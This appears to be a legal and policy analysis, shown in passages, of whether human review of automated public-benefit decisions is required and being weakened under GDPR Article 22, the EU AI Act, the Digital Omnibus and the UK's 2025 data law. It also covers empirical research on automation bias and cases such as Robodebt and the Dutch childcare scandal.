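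The wording of Article 111(2) might also delay the right to an explanation. It suspends "this Regulation", not just the chapter on high-risk duties, for operators of older systems, and those operators include the deployers who must give the explanation. Under a separate deadline, AI components of the EU's own large databases for borders, visas and policing must comply by the end of 2030 if they were in service before 2 August 2027.

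### The three housing-benefit decisions under the Act

As the Commission reads it, the AI Act does not cover Version A, the simple income check, so the tenant depends on national law and Article 22 of the GDPR.

The Act makes the most difference in version B, where an official confirms a risk score. This use is on the Act's high-risk list, and the system cannot be exempted because it profiles people. The agency must assess the effects on fundamental rights, assign trained overseers and tell the tenant about the system. If the official really weighs each case, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, but the tenant can still ask what role the score played. If the official clicks through two hundred scores in a morning, the agency may have breached Article 26 of the AI Act and could be fined if national law allows that for public bodies. Even then, the Act does not void the decision, so the tenant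 would have to rely on other law to get her benefit back.

In version C, the model stops payments by itself and keeps revising its own rules. French law requires an authority to control and validate such changes before it lets the algorithm decide alone, but the AI Act has no equivalent rule. The Act does require the provider to limit feedback loops, in which biased results distort what the system learns next, and to let overseers monitor, override and stop the model. An agency could meet all these requirements without anyone opening the tenant's file. The agency would still need a law that authorises the automated decision and guarantees human intervention, because Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR's requirements in place.

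## Why require a human decision, and does human review deliver one?

Article 22 of the GDPR, the French conditions and the AI Act all treat a person's involvement as a safeguard, although they require different amounts of it. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a "human in the loop" is quickly becoming American policymakers' default safeguard for AI in government, but thinks the idea needs much closer scrutiny. This safeguard assumes that a person can contribute something a program cannot, and that officials who review a program's output actually contribute it.

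### What an official is supposed to add

The most familiar reason for requiring a human decision is that people's circumstances differ in ways that no rule anticipates. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms cannot yet handle, and perhaps never will. They add that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. For example, an agency legally required to decide whether a tenant's family is in hardship may end up comparing scores for income, arrears and household size instead.

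For this reason to hold, the official must be able to find out facts the system lacks, for instance by phoning the tenant, and the law must let those facts affect the decision. An official who may only compare an income with a fixed ceiling can do little more than correct a wrong figure. Attention to individuals also conflicts with equal treatment. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes frontline officials as having to follow the same rules for everyone while responding to each person's situation, and no formula gives the right balance.

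A human decision also gives the tenant someone who can answer for it. *Better together*, an article on oversight under the AI Act, links human oversight to accountability and empathy as well as to correcting bias. But an official can only answer for a decision that she had the power to change and can explain in her own words. Without that power, she may just take the blame. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. Green recounts that the three companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the officers' investigation. The officers had investigated badly, but they had not chosen the system, which the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

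Officials may also catch errors that the designers missed. To do this, they need evidence about the case other than the system's score, and some idea of what the system leaves out. They also have to be right more often than wrong when they overrule it, or their review will add more errors than it removes.

The last reason is that officials can refuse unlawful orders, which is the check on the state that Kulveit and colleagues fear losing. This requires more from human review than the other reasons do. An unlawful policy usually reaches an official as a series of ordinary-looking files, so she has to recognise what they have in common. She must also be able to refuse without losing her job, and her refusal has to obstruct the policy, which it doesn't if the file just passes to a colleague or back to the program.

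### The argument for a better machine

The legal scholar Aziz Huq thinks none of this justifies a general right to a human decision. His article "A Right to a Human Decision", discussed in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, finds each possible justification inadequate: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, and harmful effects on others. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.

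A risk score is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. For example, about 30% of the tenants given a 30% chance of no longer being entitled should turn out not to be entitled. Huq wants review to focus on how well the whole tool performs and whether it can improve. In his Psyche essay, *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he warns that letting individuals appeal to human reviewers can increase the number of errors. If most appeals come from wealthy parents whose children deserved their low grades, fallible reviewers may raise grades that were correct.

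Human review can add more errors than it removes even when the reviewers are fairly good, which supports Huq's view. Suppose a program decides 10,000 claims and gets 500 wrong. Officials review every claim and catch 400 of the errors, but they also wrongly change 5% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 475 errors and leaves the agency with 575. If a better program gets only 100 wrong, the same officials catch 80 of those errors but wrongly change 495 correct decisions. The agency then has 515 errors, more than five times as many as the program made by itself.

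The second calculation matters more as systems improve. In 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. That doesn't show they judge housing claims well, but an agency can no longer assume its officials would do better. Officials are also slow, and two of them may treat the same hardship differently. Even Green, a strong critic of government algorithms, cites evidence that they can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. One could go further than Huq and require an agency to automate whenever a machine does better.

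Huq is right that a decision is not better just because a person made it. But his alternative has problems too. Counting errors treats them all as equal, yet wrongly losing rent money harms a tenant more than wrongly paying it harms an agency. If the program's 500 errors were mostly wrongful payments and the officials' 475 were mostly wrongful refusals, many people would prefer the higher total.

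Calibrating a machine also requires someone to know the right answers. When a program rejects a claim, the agency usually doesn't find out whether the claimant was entitled unless somebody investigates. So a right to a well-calibrated machine would still require officials to decide a sample of cases carefully, preferably without seeing the machine's score. And even a perfectly calibrated system can carry out an unlawful policy, so Huq's right does not replace officials who can refuse to apply it.

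Green takes a position between the two. He accepts that a general right to a human decision may be inadvisable, but thinks individual justice requires human judgment where a decision involves ethical and contextual analysis. His view is close to Finland's rule, which reserves individual assessment for an official.

### What people do with a machine's advice

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty of them restricted decisions made solely by machines, fourteen emphasised officials' discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. He compared them with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of the three kinds of policy calls for.

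Some of that research concerns automation bias, which persists even when people have been trained and explicitly told to check the system. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often override risk assessments, but frequently to detain people despite a recommendation to release them, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations of a system's recommendations do not reliably help either. In several experiments, they made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong.

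Green mentions an evaluation that counts against his view. It found that staff using the child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County overrode many of the tool's errors. This finding deserves more weight than he gives it, because it comes from caseworkers handling real reports, while much of the other evidence comes from experiments with simulated decisions.

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report a large experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on whether human oversight prevents discrimination. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants had earlier added up numbers against the clock or played a game in which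 they decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the applicants they chose had done well.

Of these professionals, 460 decided without AI. Another 474 had advice from a "fair" model that did not use gender or nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" model that used both. The generic model strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

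The warning did not help much, since people followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic model, participants discriminated against women.

They did this without following the advice closely. Even when the model graded one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the model's recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the participants as averse to algorithms, and found no automation bias. This makes the result more worrying for a regulator, because an inspector looking for rubber-stamping would have found plenty of independent choices even though the model's bias still affected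 the outcome.

The researchers also interviewed volunteers from the experiment. When fairness and their employer's interests conflicted, the volunteers put the employer first. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment is limited as evidence about public administration because the participants worked in companies, only a few euros were at stake, and they chose between two people, whereas a benefits official decides whether one person meets the legal conditions.

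Officials may also follow advice selectively. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave Dutch police officers a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers trusted and followed its recommendations when these agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations had no effect on their trust. An experienced officer could therefore correct a faulty recommendation, but a fair system will do little to correct a prejudiced officer.

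Gaudeul and colleagues cite similar work by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who asked participants to assess teachers. In their first study, the prediction contradicted other evidence, and participants deferred to it no more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. A later study varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants tended to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether a person or an algorithm had made it. A benefits official who already distrusts a group of claimants may accept high risk scores for that group and question them for everyone else.

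These experiments predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 and tested only scores and short recommendations, such as a grade and a row of plus signs. A current language model can draft a whole decision with reasons. The experiments don't show whether an official would find a fluent draft harder to doubt, or easier to check if it points to the right documents.

### Poland's job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. A caseworker interviewed each person and entered the answers into a program, which gave each answer up to eight points and proposed a profile. The caseworker could accept the proposed profile without justification but had to justify choosing a different one. Caseworkers changed fewer than 4% of the profiles.

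Staff agreed with the tool this often even though 44% of them called it useless in their everyday work, according to an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). Many treated the computer as the final decision-maker. Others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and sometimes adjusted it to suit what the unemployed person wanted. Some caseworkers also influenced the result earlier, by choosing which answers to enter. The override rate can therefore be low both when officials never consider the case and when they make up their minds before the program runs.

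The ministry's internal documents show that it tuned the formula to put about 60% of unemployed people in the middle profile and 20% in each of the others. Even the most careful caseworker could not have spotted this from a single file, because the ministry had set the proportions for the whole country. The system reached the constitutional court only after a campaign by the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights organisation, and a referral by the human rights commissioner. The court ruled against its legal basis in 2018, and the government dropped the system the following year.

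### Two scandals, and who was at fault

Gaudeul and colleagues mention the Dutch childcare benefits affair as a scandal in which automated decision-making led to discrimination. The tax authority used a model to score applications for the risk of errors or fraud, and not having Dutch citizenship could raise an applicant's score. Officials then checked the high-scoring applications themselves, but the system did not show why a score was high, so they began with a suspicion they could not test.

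Much of the damage had little to do with the model. The authority made parents repay large sums, sometimes a whole year's benefit, over small mistakes. It read the law as requiring this, and the highest administrative court accepted that reading until 2019. Human investigators also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the agency that arranged their childcare. In 2017 an in-house lawyer warned that the authority had acted unlawfully in one of these cases, but her superiors did not follow her advice. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned a month later.

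Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, relied much more on automation. It took people's annual income from tax records, averaged it across the year's fortnights, and compared the result with what they had reported while receiving benefits. But their entitlement depended on what they actually earned each fortnight. Someone might earn A$26,000 in six months of work, then honestly report no income while claiming benefits for the next six. Averaging made it look as if they had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while unemployed. Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, but the scheme largely left people to disprove any resulting debt themselves.

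Removing that investigation took away officials' best chance to notice the mistake, and the software repeated it hundreds of thousands of times. Still, the central fault was a policy that treated an average as proof of a debt. Officials doing the same calculation by hand would have produced equally unlawful debts, though more slowly. Lawyers in the social services department had warned in 2014 that the plan did not fit the legislation. A royal commission set out these failures in 2023.

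A right to a human decision would have added little in the Netherlands, where officials were already making the decisions. It would have helped more if officials had known the reasons for a score and the law had clearly allowed small repayments for small mistakes. In Australia, a duty to establish each person's fortnightly income before claiming a debt would have prevented many errors and might have made the scheme too expensive to run. In both countries, people inside the government recognised that something was unlawful but lacked the power to stop it. Employing people who can object is therefore a weak protection against unlawful orders.

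### How many files can ten people read?

Reviewers also need time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule.

The agency's model proposes 6,000 refusals of housing benefit a week. Ten officials review them, and each has 30 hours a week for the work after meetings, training and leave. Together they have 18,000 minutes, or three minutes per file. That might be enough to compare two figures, but reading a claim with bank statements and letters takes about 20 minutes.

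The average is also misleading, because overruling a refusal takes longer than confirming it. An official can confirm a refusal with one click, but to overrule it she has to phone the tenant, find the missing document and write down her reasons, which takes 45 minutes. If the ten officials overrule 5% of the refusals, those 300 files take 13,500 minutes, leaving 47 seconds for each of the other 5,700.

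Even if the officials spent no time on the files they confirmed, they could overrule only 400 a week, just under 7%. If the model were wrong in 10% of cases, at least 200 tenants would wrongly lose their benefit every week, even if the officials knew which refusals were wrong. A manager might overestimate the model's accuracy from the override rate, which would mostly reflect the number of staff.

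Review becomes a formality once officials no longer have time to find a reason to disagree and act on it. Spending 20 minutes on each of the 6,000 files would take 2,000 hours a week, or 67 officials, not counting the extra time needed to overrule the model. With ten officials, the agency could read 900 files properly. It could choose those in which a tenant reports unusual circumstances or contests the result, and add a random sample to learn how often the model is wrong. Fully automating the other 5,100 decisions would be more honest than having an official click on all 6,000, but the agency could do so only if a law authorised it.

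### What makes involvement meaningful

Reviewers need the power to overrule the system, but the American judges had that power and often used it badly. Reviewers also need information that does not come from the system. An agency could have officials form a provisional view before they see the score, at least in a sample of cases, and record how often they change their minds after seeing it. This would reveal some influence of the kind that went unnoticed in the Joint Research Centre's experiment.

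Agreeing with the program should take an official about as much effort as disagreeing with it. The Polish rule made agreement easier because officials had to justify only departures from the program. An agency could require a short reason in both cases, although busy officials may paste in a stock phrase. It should also base workloads on how long an official needs to overrule a decision, and make sure nobody loses pay or promotion for working more slowly.

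Officials cannot improve if they never learn whether they were right. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for feedback. An agency could provide it by having a second official investigate some cases in full, including some where the reviewer agreed with the system. The agency should break down the results by group, because a reviewer can be accurate on average and still accept harsher decisions about foreigners or single mothers.

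Green would require much of this evidence before an agency adopts an algorithm. Under his proposal, the agency must explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show that the planned human oversight works. It may use the system only after public review and approval. This would have given people a chance to question the Polish quotas, which caseworkers could not see. Green also argues that an algorithm that needs many overrides should be improved or withdrawn. That goes slightly too far, since a program can be reliable for salaried tenants but very unreliable for self-employed ones. If the agency can tell the two groups apart beforehand, it can send the self-employed tenants' cases directly to officials.

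None of these measures ensures that anyone can stop an unlawful policy. The Dutch lawyer could write a memo, but she could not stop the agency from collecting the money. To stop such a policy, an official who finds the same fault in fifty files needs a way to halt the whole batch until someone independent of her managers has examined it, and legal protection for her job in the meantime.

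## Have these protections already been weakened?

The United Kingdom has replaced its version of Article 22 of the GDPR with looser rules, and the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The EU's version of Article 22 is unchanged, but the EU institutions have been working on an amendment to it since November 2025.

The amendment is part of the Digital Omnibus, a European Commission package meant to simplify several digital laws. Lawmakers finished the part on the AI Act in July 2026 and are still negotiating the part on data protection.

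### The Commission's version

Article 22 currently opens with a right and then lists exceptions. The Commission proposed that it open instead by stating that a decision with significant effects "may be based solely on automated processing, including profiling, only where" one of the three exceptions applies. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a negotiating draft of 22 June, reproduces the Commission's wording together with the changes that national governments wanted.

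The two versions logically forbid the same things, because an agency that may automate a decision only in three cases may not do so in any other. But the Commission's version no longer gives anyone a right. Courts also tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and an agency's lawyer could argue that conditions on a permission need not be read as strictly. In their joint opinion of February 2026, the EU's data protection authorities asked lawmakers to keep the prohibition in principle that the Court of Justice had confirmed in SCHUFA.

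In its other change, the Commission wanted the exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract to apply "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". For example, the Austrian phone operator that refused CK a contract needs to decide whether a customer is likely to pay. A regulator can currently ask why a machine has to make that decision when an employee could look at the application. Under the Commission's text, the operator would only have to show that it needs the decision.

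The Commission was responding to a real problem. A person could make almost any decision that a program makes, only more slowly, so under a very strict reading of "necessary" the contract exception would almost never apply. But regulators have not read the word that strictly. In their 2018 guidelines, they accept that a company with tens of thousands of job applications may need a program to sift out the irrelevant ones. The Commission's text would extend the exception to a company with twenty applications.

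An accompanying recital would have directed companies to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems. Having a person decide was not among the options to be compared.

### What the governments changed

National governments negotiate in the Council of the EU, where member states take six-month turns chairing the talks and drafting compromises. The first draft, the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (20 February 2026), dropped the amendment to Article 22 altogether. EDRi, the European network of digital rights groups, welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

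Two months later the amendment returned in a milder form. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, says that several governments had asked for a compromise. The new draft restored the "right not to be subject to a decision" and kept the GDPR's three exceptions unchanged. The words "regardless of whether" were therefore dropped from the article, but their substance moved to recital 38, which explains that a company relying on the contract exception does not have to show that only a machine could make the decision.

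The Council of the EU's 21 May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), contains the same compromise. The Council's 11 June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), records no further change to the article or the recital. Under the 22 June draft, people keep the right unless "such processing" is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on consent.

The June draft differs slightly from the GDPR in requiring a law to authorise the processing rather than the decision. A tenant could use this difference to challenge an agency whose statute lets it decide on benefits but does not mention automation. The difference is probably accidental, because the chair described the text as preserving the existing structure.

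The governments were due to approve the draft at the end of June. *Digital Omnibus*, by the industry association AAVIT, reports that eight states led by Germany asked for more time and that the Council took the item off its agenda. Ireland took over the Council presidency in July, and the Council announced an agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

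*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, by White, notes that the October position keeps the GDPR's definition of personal data. But the position also revives an article on using personal data for AI that the spring drafts had deleted. *AI* (2026), by noyb, the privacy organisation of the activist Max Schrems, calls that article "digital expropriation". Since the governments reopened such a large question between June and October, they may also have changed the June wording of Article 22.

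The European Parliament has no position yet. Its members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the data protection part, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that scores the amendments by their effect on privacy. Rudl expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Only then can it negotiate a final text with the Council, so the EU will miss the December 2026 deadline that its heads of state and government set. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that any line can still change until there is a deal.

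### What would change for a public authority

Public authorities mainly rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, and neither the Commission's text nor the June draft loosens it. An agency that wants software to stop someone's housing benefit would still need the same kind of statute.

The contract exception matters to public bodies that deal with people through contracts. Suppose the tenant applies for a flat from a municipal housing company, and a program turns her down. The company would argue that it needs a decision before it can sign a lease. Under the Commission's text, it would not matter that the company employs people who could have read her application. Under the June draft, the company would have to rely on the recital to make that point. Under either text, she could still ask for a person to intervene.

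The governments also left a known gap in the text. The June draft again expressly guarantees human intervention only for decisions based on a contract or consent. For decisions authorised by law, people still depend on the SCHUFA judgment for that protection. Adding one letter to the list of exceptions would have put the protection into the article itself, making it harder for a later court to reinterpret.

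Another change, to the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR, could affect tenants more. People use this right to find out how a program reached its result, as CK did. The Commission wanted to let organisations refuse or charge for a request if the person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A tenant who asks how a program assessed her usually wants her benefit back. An agency could try to argue that this is such a purpose, although she also needs to know whether its data about her are correct. EDRi (2026) warns that the change would weaken a central tool for uncovering discrimination and unlawful processing.

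The governments replaced this test with a narrower one, under which the organisation has to show abusive intent. The recital in the May draft gives examples, including requests made only to provoke a refusal and then claim compensation, and requests intended to burden public authorities. An agency might try to use the second example against a campaign in which hundreds of claimants request explanations at the same time, but it would have to show that they meant to cause trouble and were not simply looking for answers.

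The duty to tell people about automated decisions would remain. The June draft lets some small organisations, such as craftsmen and sports clubs, give their customers or members less information, but not if they make automated decisions under Article 22. According to the May recital, this exception is also not meant for dealings with public authorities.

### Clarification or reduction?

The Commission has said that the package is not meant to weaken protection and that the standard of fundamental rights stays the same. On Article 22, it can argue that organisations need to know when they may automate decisions, and that the three exceptions already allow this. The Irish minister Helen McEntee made a similar case for the October agreement, saying in The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) that it simplifies the rules while "maintaining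 high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights".

In *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, sees a move away from the general ban on automated decisions. EDRi focuses on the contract exception and expects automation to become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention becoming a formality.

A clarification should not make lawful anything that a regulator could previously have stopped. The new opening sentence probably passes this test, because "only where" still excludes everything outside the list, so AK Europa's description is too strong. The wider contract exception fails the test, because a regulator can currently object to a small company that automates its refusals just for convenience, and under the Commission's text that objection would no longer work. EDRi is right to call this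 a significant extension of what companies may do.

Recital 38 in the Council's drafts is harder to assess. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the pro-reform law and economics blog Truth on the Market, complains that much of what is left of the GDPR changes has moved into recitals and guidance. But even a non-binding recital can have a large effect on how Article 22 is interpreted. The Court of Justice used recital 71 in SCHUFA to strengthen people's safeguards, and it could use recital 38 in the same way to relax the contract exception. Moving the sentence from the article to a recital therefore made the reduction in protection less certain but did not undo it.

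Many businesses think the governments gave up too much. Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business confederation, accuses the Council of going in completely the wrong direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*. Denmark worried that little simplification was left, in written comments compiled on 4 June in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026). In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) writes that industry finds the reform too slow and digital rights groups think it goes too far. Dissatisfaction on both sides doesn't show that the compromise is sound, and these complaints are about the whole package, of which Article 22 is a small part.

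Nobody has measured what the amendment would do. The Council's note of 11 June acknowledges that the lack of an impact assessment made the negotiations harder and that a significant number of governments had raised the issue. The lack of an assessment was one of the governments' reasons for deleting a proposed mechanism for refusing cookies automatically, but they kept the recital on automated decisions, which had not been assessed either.

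### The United Kingdom's new default

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR as domestic law after leaving the EU. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with four new articles, 22A to 22D, on 5 February 2026.

An organisation in the UK may now fully automate most significant decisions, meaning those with legal or similarly significant effects. It needs one of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, but the decision no longer has to fall under an exception for contracts, legal authorisation or consent. Under Article 22B, the organisation still needs explicit consent to use sensitive data, such as health data, in a fully automated decision, unless a substantial public interest justifies it and the decision is necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. It also cannot fully automate a decision when relying on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal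 ground for purposes such as detecting crime.

Article 22C requires the organisation to tell people about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards also apply where a statute authorises the decision. The British text is better on this point than the GDPR, which leaves that protection to case law.

The Act also clarifies that a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. That should help the tenant in version B, whose official confirms risk scores without reading the files. But Article 22D allows the government to specify by regulation when human involvement counts as meaningful, which requires Parliament's approval but not a new Act. A minister could therefore propose that confirming a score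 is enough. If Parliament approved, the tenant's decision would no longer count as solely automated, and the tenant would lose the safeguards.

Public bodies usually process personal data because they need it for a task the law gives them, as when a council pays housing benefit. Before February 2026, the council also needed a law authorising it to decide by machine, but now it needs one only if it uses sensitive data. This changes little for some national benefits, because the Social Security Act 1998 already allowed a computer to make decisions if an official was responsible for operating it. General administrative law still applies, so a council may not let a program ignore facts that the council must consider by law.

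In the earlier example of 10,000 tenants, 50 of whom object, all 10,000 decisions are unlawful under Article 22 of the GDPR unless a law authorises them. In the UK, the agency now owes those 50 people human intervention, and the other 9,950 decisions stand as long as it told all the tenants about the decisions and gave them a way to challenge them. The UK has in effect adopted the right to object that some scholars found in Article 22 before the Court of Justice rejected that reading.

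### Postponing a duty before it applies

The EU has delayed the AI Act's duties for listed high-risk uses, including decisions on benefits, by sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Negotiators reached a deal on 6 May 2026 and the governments' representatives confirmed it a week later, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026). The amendment took effect in July, weeks before the original August 2026 deadline.

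Although the amendment took away some protections, it also banned AI tools that remove the clothing from pictures of real people, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Ireland's digital moment*.

For public authorities, the grace period for older systems can make the delay much longer than sixteen months. Under the original timetable, an agency that starts using a risk model in January 2027 would have had to assign trained overseers from the first day. Now it usually has until August 2030, so claimants could wait more than three and a half years for that oversight.

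One can argue that the delay takes nothing away from anyone, because no agency had to comply yet, no claimant had relied on the duties, and the final level of protection is the same. Suppliers also had good reason to ask for more time, because the standards explaining how to comply are late. A deadline that honest suppliers cannot meet may produce hurried paperwork without improving oversight.

However, the legislature had already adopted the duties and set a date for them to apply. In the case about old cars, the Belgian constitutional court compared the change with the rule already adopted, even though nobody had yet applied that rule. By that standard, the AI Act postponement temporarily reduces protection, and it remains to be decided whether the reasons for the postponement justify that reduction.

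These reasons justify the delay better for suppliers than for agencies. A supplier needs to know what the technical standards will require when it designs a system. An agency does not need a European standard to choose competent officials, give them the authority to overrule a system and tell claimants that it uses one. Lawmakers could have kept the original date for these duties, at least for systems whose suppliers already provided adequate instructions. They could also have stopped agencies from using the extra months to introduce new systems that stay exempt until 2030, which would have made the delay easier to defend.

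### Comparing the changes

| Change | Right or prohibition | Exceptions | Safeguards | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's text on Article 22 (proposed, November 2025) | A permission with conditions replaces the right | Wider for contracts | Human intervention stays; agencies could refuse more access requests | Regulators lose an objection to needless automation of contract decisions |
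| Council's draft of Article 22 (June 2026) | The right stays | Same in the article; a recital loosens the contract test | Human intervention stays; agencies must demonstrate abuse to refuse access for that reason | Much depends on how courts use the recital |
| UK Act (in force since February 2026) | The general prohibition ends; limits remain, mainly for sensitive data | Most decisions no longer need one | Information, representations, human intervention and a way to contest | Regulators can act on missing safeguards, but usually not on automation itself |
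| AI Act postponement (in force since July 2026) | The Act gives no general right to a human decision | Older public systems have until August 2030, and more systems now qualify | Oversight duties start sixteen months later | Authorities cannot enforce these duties before they apply |

The British change goes furthest and is the only one of the four to have removed a restriction already in force for public bodies. In the EU, the postponement has had the larger practical effect so far, because the amendment to Article 22 is still a proposal and would not change the exception for decisions authorised by law.

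The UK Act and both versions of Article 22 still let people ask for human intervention. But the UK has reduced the set of decisions that a human must make even if nobody asks, and the Commission proposed to do the same for contracts. France made a similar change in 2018, when it widened the exceptions for public decisions and required an official to decide any appeal. This is a convenient way for a legislature to save money, because an agency pays for a reviewer only when someone complains.

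## Does any higher law stop a legislature from lowering them?

Article 22 of the GDPR would override a French statute that let benefit agencies stop payments automatically and gave tenants no way to ask for a human review. But the European Parliament and the Council can amend Article 22. Only higher-ranking law, mainly the EU treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, can stop them from weakening it.

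The GDPR sets only a minimum that national parliaments must keep. Finland's requirement that people write the decision rules in advance and France's exclusion of sensitive data go beyond that minimum. Either parliament could cut its rules back to it unless its own constitution prevented this.

### What the Charter protects

The Charter applies to everything the EU institutions do, and to member states when they implement EU law. An agency that processes a tenant's personal data must follow the GDPR, so the Charter's data protection rules generally cover its program even though housing benefit is a national matter.

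No article of the Charter mentions human decision-making. Article 8 gives everyone a right to protection of their personal data. Authorities must process the data fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or another legitimate basis in law. People can see their data and have errors corrected, and an independent authority supervises compliance. A fully automated benefits system could meet all these requirements.

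Article 41, on good administration, comes closer to what people expect from an official. It includes the rights to be heard before an unfavourable measure, to see one's file and to receive reasons. But it binds only the EU's own institutions and bodies. National authorities owe similar duties under a general principle of EU law, but only when they apply EU law. Article 41 also does not specify who must do the hearing. When the Charter was written, only a person could read a tenant's letter and answer its arguments. A language model can now produce such an answer, so an agency could claim to have heard the tenant without involving a person.

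Article 47 of the Charter guarantees an effective remedy before an independent and impartial tribunal. The Court of Justice (CJEU) has derived detailed requirements from it for how judges are appointed and when they can be dismissed, which make little sense unless the judges are people. The Charter therefore protects human decision-making most strongly at the last stage, in court. This protection helps only tenants who sue, and the court might check only whether the agency acted lawfully, without deciding the claim afresh.

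People can invoke Article 47 only if they rely on a right that EU law already gives them, as the CJEU confirmed in *Repubblika* (2021), a case about judges in Malta. If the EU deleted Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 47 would still protect a tenant's remedies for inaccurate data or a refused access request, but it would not restore the right to have a human intervene.

Governments and the EU legislature may limit Charter rights only if they meet the conditions in Article 52(1). The limit must be provided for by law, respect the essence of the right, serve a recognised public interest, and be necessary and proportionate. The CJEU can strike down EU legislation that fails this test, as it did in 2014 with an entire directive that had required telecoms companies to store data about everyone's communications.

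However, under this test a court would ask whether the remaining protection is adequate, rather than compare it with the previous law. It could therefore uphold a large reduction if the original protection was generous. Repealing Article 22 might not by itself count as a limit on anyone's rights. The limit would arguably come later, when a national law let a program decide without safeguards, and a tenant might have to wait for that law before she could bring a challenge.

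### Human review of airline passengers

The best evidence that the Charter can require human review comes from the CJEU's judgment in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). Under a 2016 directive, airlines send details of each booking, such as the route, payment and baggage, to a national passenger information unit. The unit's computers compare these details with police databases and with criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. A Belgian human rights association challenged Belgium's version of the scheme, and the Belgian constitutional court asked the CJEU whether the directive complied with the Charter.

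In 2018 and 2019, individual review showed that at least five out of six passengers the computers had flagged were false matches.

The judges held that the scheme's suitability "essentially depends" on the human check that follows. An official must review every match individually before the unit passes it to the police or another authority, and must drop it if there is no reasonable suspicion or if the result looks discriminatory. Member states must give these officials clear criteria and enough resources, and the units must keep records of their reviews. The police may not rely solely on the automated match to take a decision that seriously affects a passenger. If the official and the computer disagree, the police must, where applicable, prefer the official's conclusion, which is more than most rules on human oversight require.

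The CJEU also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their criteria or weights "without human intervention or review", mainly because the directive allows only "pre-determined" criteria. The court added that such systems could make the human check pointless. If nobody can understand why a program flagged a passenger, the passenger may also lose the effective remedy that Article 47 guarantees.

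It matters whether these duties come from the Charter or from the directive, because the EU legislature can rewrite a directive. The directive already required individual review and prohibited decisions based only on automated processing, so on a narrow view the judges were just applying it. The commentary *A Directive altered beyond recognition* quotes the passages on machine learning and on clear review criteria. Its title is apt, because the CJEU kept the directive in force by interpreting it very strictly.

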